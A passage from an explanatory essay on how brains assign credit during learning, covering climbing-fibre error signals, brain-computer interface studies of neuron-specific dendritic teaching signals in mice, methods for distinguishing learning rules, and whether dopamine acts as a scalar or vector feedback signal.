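Climbing fibres are also highly specialised. One may respond only to touch on a small patch of skin, and another only to an image that slips across the retina in a particular direction. This specialisation looks more like vector feedback than a single error for the whole movement. It also creates what Bouvier and colleagues call the bicycle problem. A cyclist's arms must learn from errors of balance, yet the climbing fibres for an arm region may respond only to touch on the arm. This problem could be solved if several regions with different error signals controlled the same muscle, or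 if electrical connections between cells in the olive spread an error more widely. There is some evidence for both, but the second is inconsistent with most recordings.

Bouvier and colleagues suggest testing for the rule in living animals by comparing complex spikes during a movement with the firing in later attempts. If the rule operates, an isolated complex spike should be followed by more ordinary spikes at the same moment in later attempts, and a complex spike with another a tenth of a second after it should be followed by fewer. The standard theory predicts fewer in both cases, so recordings from the regions that control hand or limb movements could distinguish it from the proposed rule.

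## Does the cortex send each neuron its own teaching signal?

A teaching signal must push a neuron's activity in the direction that improves performance. Recordings during ordinary learning can show that activity changed as performance improved, but they can't show whether a signal pushed a neuron in the right direction. Suppose researchers record a neuron in the motor cortex of someone learning the piano, and find that a signal reaches its dendrites after every wrong note. Nobody knows whether that neuron should fire more or less to improve the playing, because its effect on the fingers passes through many other cells.

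A brain-computer interface removes this obstacle. It records chosen neurons and converts their activity into a cursor movement or a reward, using a formula that the experimenter sets, so the experimenter knows which way each neuron should change. An early example was Fetz and Baker's meter, which let monkeys earn food with the firing of one neuron. According to *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, animals can adapt within tens to hundreds of trials when researchers change how the recorded neurons move a cursor.

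### Opposite signals at the dendrites

*Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2026) describes how Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues used such an interface to look for teaching signals in mice, work they published in *Nature* in February 2026. Eight to ten neurons in each mouse controlled a visual display. To earn a sugary reward, the mouse had to make some of these neurons more active and others less. The neurons were active enough for the first rewards to come by chance. Within a week, the mice had learned to switch on the right neurons and leave the others inactive.

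Francioni tracked the neurons' dendrites and cell bodies every day with a microscope and fluorescent indicators. As the mice learned, the two groups of neurons received opposing signals at their dendrites. When the researchers inhibited these dendritic signals, the mice failed to learn the task. Harnett calls this the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from neuron-specific teaching signals.

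The comparison with the cell bodies is essential because the task itself requires one group of neurons to be active and the other quiet on a successful attempt. Spikes travel back from the cell body into the dendrites, so the dendrites of the two groups could differ even without a teaching signal. Dendritic activity is evidence of teaching only if the cell's own firing does not explain it.

### What the signals rule out

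Suppose neuron A moves the display up, neuron B moves it down, and the mouse gets a reward if the display rises far enough. After a failed attempt, A should become more active and B less. A drop in dopamine that reached both cells would have the same sign for each. If their dendrites receive opposite signals, something in the brain must already distinguish A from B, which counts against a purely scalar account of how these cells learn.

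The mice's success alone would not have shown that each neuron gets its own teaching signal. Node perturbation, which uses only scalar feedback, can also train groups A and B in opposite directions. If the display depends on a single number, such as the difference between A and B, node perturbation should be only about three times slower than gradient descent, and a week of practice could easily allow for that. The case against scalar feedback therefore depends on the evidence from the dendrites.

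The blocking experiment shows that the mice needed either the signals or something else that the manipulation removed in order to learn. Dendrites also receive ordinary input and help the cell fire in bursts, and a cell that lost these functions might fail to learn under any rule. Reversing the signals in one group of neurons would be a more specific test. If they are teaching signals, those neurons should then change in the wrong direction.

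The results do not show that the cortex uses backpropagation. The chosen neurons control the display directly, so each needs only the display's error with a plus or minus sign. The experiment did not test whether the cortex can work out the errors of neurons that affect the display only through other neurons.

The brain also needs to know the sign of each neuron's effect on the display. A computer links the neurons to the display, so there is no synapse whose strength the brain could copy. The mouse has to learn through experience that extra activity in A raises the display and extra activity in B lowers it. Its brain could store this in return connections, as in the methods that learn feedback from noise, and then use them to send A and B opposite errors. If so, the opposing signals should be weak or wrong at first and improve with practice.

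In songbirds, someone who recorded only in RA might find instructive signals from LMAN that are specific to each neuron, and miss the scalar dopamine feedback to Area X that shaped them. The mouse cortex could likewise receive neuron-specific signals from an area that learned them from reward.

### One step back from the output

A test of backpropagation would have to include neurons that affect the display only through other neurons, and the experimenters would need to know how strong those effects are. *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* (Daie, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) measured such effects in the motor cortex of mice. In each session, a single neuron controlled a motor that moved a reward port towards the mouse, and the mouse had ten seconds to bring the port within reach of its tongue.

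The mice improved within minutes. By the fortieth trial, the controlling neuron's average response was 2.2 times as large as at the start. Its activity just before the reward also tended to increase more than other neurons' activity did, though not reliably. In the median session, its increase ranked at the 86th percentile, but in a quarter of the sessions it ranked at the 15th percentile or lower.

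After each session, the researchers used light to activate groups of ten neurons and recorded how the surrounding cells responded. They compared these responses across consecutive days. When two neurons' activity had become more correlated during the task, stimulating one also tended to affect the other more strongly than before. The correlation between these changes was only 0.06, but with 82,000 pairs it was very unlikely to be due to chance. In simulations, this relationship appeared when learning changed synapses within the motor cortex, but not when it changed only the inputs from other areas.

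The largest changes were in connections involving neurons that were active before the trial began. Daie and colleagues had expected to find stronger connections from neurons active just before the reward to neurons that became more active at that time, but did not. They suggest that a targeted teaching signal might favour the early neurons because small changes there have large effects later. Alternatively, a neuromodulator might permit learning only in certain cells. The experiment shows where some of the learning happens but does not identify the learning rule.

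The two methods would be more informative together. Researchers could map how strongly each neuron affects the ones that control the display, then check whether the signal at its dendrites has the matching sign and size. Finding a match would be much better evidence for something like backpropagation than finding opposite signals at the controlling neurons.

### Dendrites and changes of rule

Other recent experiments have studied the tuft, the set of branches at the far end of a pyramidal cell's apical dendrite. In *Tuft dendrites in frontal motor cortex enable flexible learning* (2025), Maristany de las Casas, Killmann and colleagues trained mice to switch between two rules. Under rule A, a puff of air touched the whiskers on one side, a sound followed one second later, and the mouse then had to lick on the same side to get a reward. Under rule B, the reward was always on the left. The mice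 took up to two weeks to learn A, then switched to B and later back to A.

The researchers used light to activate NDNF interneurons, which inhibit the tufts. Activating them while mice prepared to respond under rule A did not affect performance. Activating them during the three seconds after the response, when the mouse found out whether it had succeeded, did not affect the switch to rule B but greatly slowed the return to rule A. The mice still performed worse the next day, without stimulation. By contrast, silencing the whole area impaired performance under both rules.

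The preprint became a paper in *Science* in 2026. In a conference abstract with the same title, Maristany de las Casas (2026) reports that inhibiting the tufts selectively impaired the acquisition of new rules and left learned behaviour intact. "New" is a little misleading, because the impaired rule was the one the mice had learned first, and inhibition did not affect the rule that was new to them. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Mechanism for flexible thinking and learning identified in the brain* (2026) states more precisely that the mice needed this dendritic plasticity only to return to the complex rule. Rule B may be easy enough to learn in another way.

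The timing of the effect suggests that the tufts help to change behaviour after an outcome. It is less clear whether each neuron's tuft receives its own teaching signal. In recordings of synaptic input to the tufts, mistakes after a rule change made some synapses more active and others less active. But the mistakes had no significant effect on calcium signals in the dendrites themselves. The inputs seem to contain information about errors that the dendrites' calcium activity does not reflect.

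The NDNF cells, however, became less active overall after such mistakes. They inhibit the tufts, so this drop in activity would make it easier for many dendrites to change at once. Maristany de las Casas and colleagues compare the cells to gatekeepers. Such a gate is closer to the third factor in a three-factor rule than to vector feedback, because it can permit learning without determining which way each neuron should change.

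Dendritic inhibition also had other effects in these experiments. When the researchers activated the NDNF cells with a drug, calcium activity fell by 77% in the dendritic shafts but hardly changed in the spines. The firing rate of the cell bodies fell by 29%, and bursts became much rarer. If the manipulation in the MIT experiment had similar side effects, they could explain some of the failure to learn.

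The role of the tufts also depends on the area and the task. *Apical dendrites of deep-layer prefrontal cortex neurons drive behavioral flexibility* (Drüke, 2026) describes recordings from mice that had to infer hidden changes in the chance of reward while foraging. Apical dendrites in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex contributed to the animals' flexibility, but those in the frontal motor area, which the rule-switching experiment had studied, did not.

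Earlier recordings had found reward signals in dendrites that were too selective to be a simple broadcast. In *Reinforcement Learning Recruits Somata and Apical Dendrites across Layers of Primary Sensory Cortex*, Lacefield, Pnevmatikakis and colleagues (2019) trained mice to release a lever when their whiskers touched a pole. In the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers, 48 of 530 dendrites responded to water that arrived at random between trials. The average response grew as the mice learned. Water had not caused such activity in an earlier task that did not involve the whiskers, so the signal depended on what the animal was learning.

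However, a response to reward or a change in the dendrites during learning is not necessarily a teaching signal. In *Learning enhances behaviorally relevant representations in apical dendrites*, mice learned to tell two stimuli apart, and the apical tufts of their neurons became more selective for both stimuli, not just the rewarded one. This change may reflect a learned representation of the task rather than a teaching signal. The two explanations are hard to separate without an interface that fixes each neuron's effect.

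### Inferring the rule from recordings

If researchers can't record the teaching signal, they might still infer the learning rule from how activity changes. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (Portes, Schmid and Murray, 2022) proposes doing this by suddenly changing the interface's formula, or decoder. A brain that relies on vector feedback would still have return weights that suit the old decoder for a while. Node perturbation has no return weights, so on average its updates follow the new decoder from the start.

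For example, suppose a cursor's position is the sum of the activities of neurons A, B and C, and the experimenter changes the sign of C's contribution, so the weights go from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, −1). If the cursor needs to move to the right, node perturbation will on average change the three neurons' activities in proportion to (1, 1, −1). Vector feedback with the old return weights will change them in proportion to (1, 1, 1). The cursor still moves to the right, because A and B outweigh C, but C becomes more active when it should become less active. An experimenter could observe this mistake.

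In a recurrent network, a change in one neuron soon affects the others, so Portes and colleagues estimate how activity at one moment leads to activity at the next, both early and late in learning. They then calculate how similar the change between the two estimates is to the change each rule predicts. In the three-neuron example, a change of (1, 1, 1) would have a similarity of 1 to the prediction for outdated vector feedback and 1/3 to the prediction for node perturbation.

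They tested the method on simulated networks that learned to move a cursor to one of four targets. The table shows when the method identified the rule used to train the network.

| Condition | Trained with vector feedback | Trained with node perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| New decoder clearly different from the old one | Correct | Correct |
| Return weights improve through noise | Correct only early in learning | Does not apply |
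| Cursor feedback strongly drives the neurons | Correct | Fails |
| Noise varies in very few directions | Unreliable | Correct |

Portes and colleagues report how similar the changes were but not how often the method picked the right rule, so its success rate is unknown. The method could work without direct knowledge of the return weights, which they estimated from the network's activity under the old decoder. It would be harder to apply to real data, because it may need long recordings from many neurons, and several kinds of learning may happen at once.

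The method can detect vector feedback only when that feedback is inaccurate. Once the return weights match the decoder, both rules predict the same average changes, so the method cannot distinguish them from recordings of activity. This is a serious limitation if brains learn their feedback from noise. It also makes direct recordings from dendrites more valuable, because they could reveal separate teaching signals even when those signals are accurate.

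For *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) trained 1,056 networks, each with one of four learning rules. They then used the results to teach a classifier to recognise each rule. Two of the rules were versions of backpropagation, one was feedback alignment, and one adjusted its return weights during learning. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, but the best classifier rarely confused the rules. Most of its mistakes were between the two versions of backpropagation, which differ mainly in the size of their steps.

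The classifier also worked well on types of network it had not been trained on, but less well when those networks had learned a very different task. It could identify the rules from synaptic strengths only if the measurements contained very little noise. It was more robust when it used the activity of several hundred neurons, especially when the measurements were far apart in time. Experimenters can already record that many neurons, which is encouraging.

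But the classifier was trained on networks whose learning rule was known, and no such examples exist for brains. If the cortex uses a rule outside the four, the classifier will still label it as one of them. Node perturbation was not among the four, because Nayebi and colleagues considered it too inefficient for networks of this size. Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether the cortex uses scalar or vector feedback.

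### Does every area receive the same dopamine signal?

In the MIT account, Harnett describes the usual view of neuromodulators as one in which "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal". There is good evidence that many dopamine neurons do respond alike. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes their responses to reward prediction errors as stereotyped, with only one number varying between neurons. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner* cites recordings in which different cells' reward responses were scaled versions of one another. It also found a similar pattern in dopamine neurons' responses to a mildly unpleasant puff of air.

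A small and a large reward might add 1 and 2 spikes in one dopamine cell, and 3 and 6 in another. The second cell's response is a scaled copy of the first's, so for credit assignment the two are still scalar feedback. The larger response could make the second cell's targets learn faster, but it would not change the direction of learning.

Other studies have found larger differences between the areas that receive dopamine. In *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026) recorded dopamine release at several sites at once while animals learned to associate cues with outcomes. In the striatum, the signal mainly reflected the reward prediction error. In the medial prefrontal cortex and part of the amygdala, it depended more on stimulus intensity.

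A dopamine signal that grows with the loudness of a sound is a problem for node perturbation in the prefrontal cortex, because it would strengthen whatever activity came before a loud sound, whether or not that activity helped. The cortex might use another chemical instead. Lacefield and colleagues point out that few dopamine fibres reach the primary sensory areas and suggest that acetylcholine may play dopamine's role there.

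Dopamine also varies within the striatum. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, the dopamine signal in the dorsolateral striatum matched a prediction error based only on the stimulus. Suppose an animal expects a reward of 0.7, of which 0.3 comes from the stimulus and 0.4 from a general expectation. If the reward is 1, the ordinary prediction error is 0.3, but the dorsolateral signal would be 0.7. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* describes a more general theory in which different dopamine cells calculate their errors from different inputs.

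The calculation may be much the same across the striatum. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, researchers stimulated cells in three parts of the striatum and measured the dopamine that followed. The responses in all three fit temporal difference learning, in which the error depends on how the prediction of future reward changes from one moment to the next. The regions seemed to discount later rewards by different amounts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

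Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* that dopamine in two parts of the rat striatum reflected errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards. Dopamine could therefore help animals learn how events are related before any reward is involved.

These differences make dopamine less uniform than a single broadcast, but they are mostly differences between regions or large groups of neurons. They could let the striatum and the prefrontal cortex learn from different events, much as the song system's own dopamine cells let a bird learn from vocal errors, but they would not supply opposite teaching signals to two neighbouring neurons.

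*Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* presents a model in which dopamine provides vector feedback. Its simulated dopamine cells send broad, unspecific connections to the striatum, yet the striatum receives an error signal detailed enough to train the network. The model uses an existing rule for learning with random feedback. Broad connections therefore do not rule out vector feedback, but nobody has yet shown that real striatal neurons use dopamine this way.
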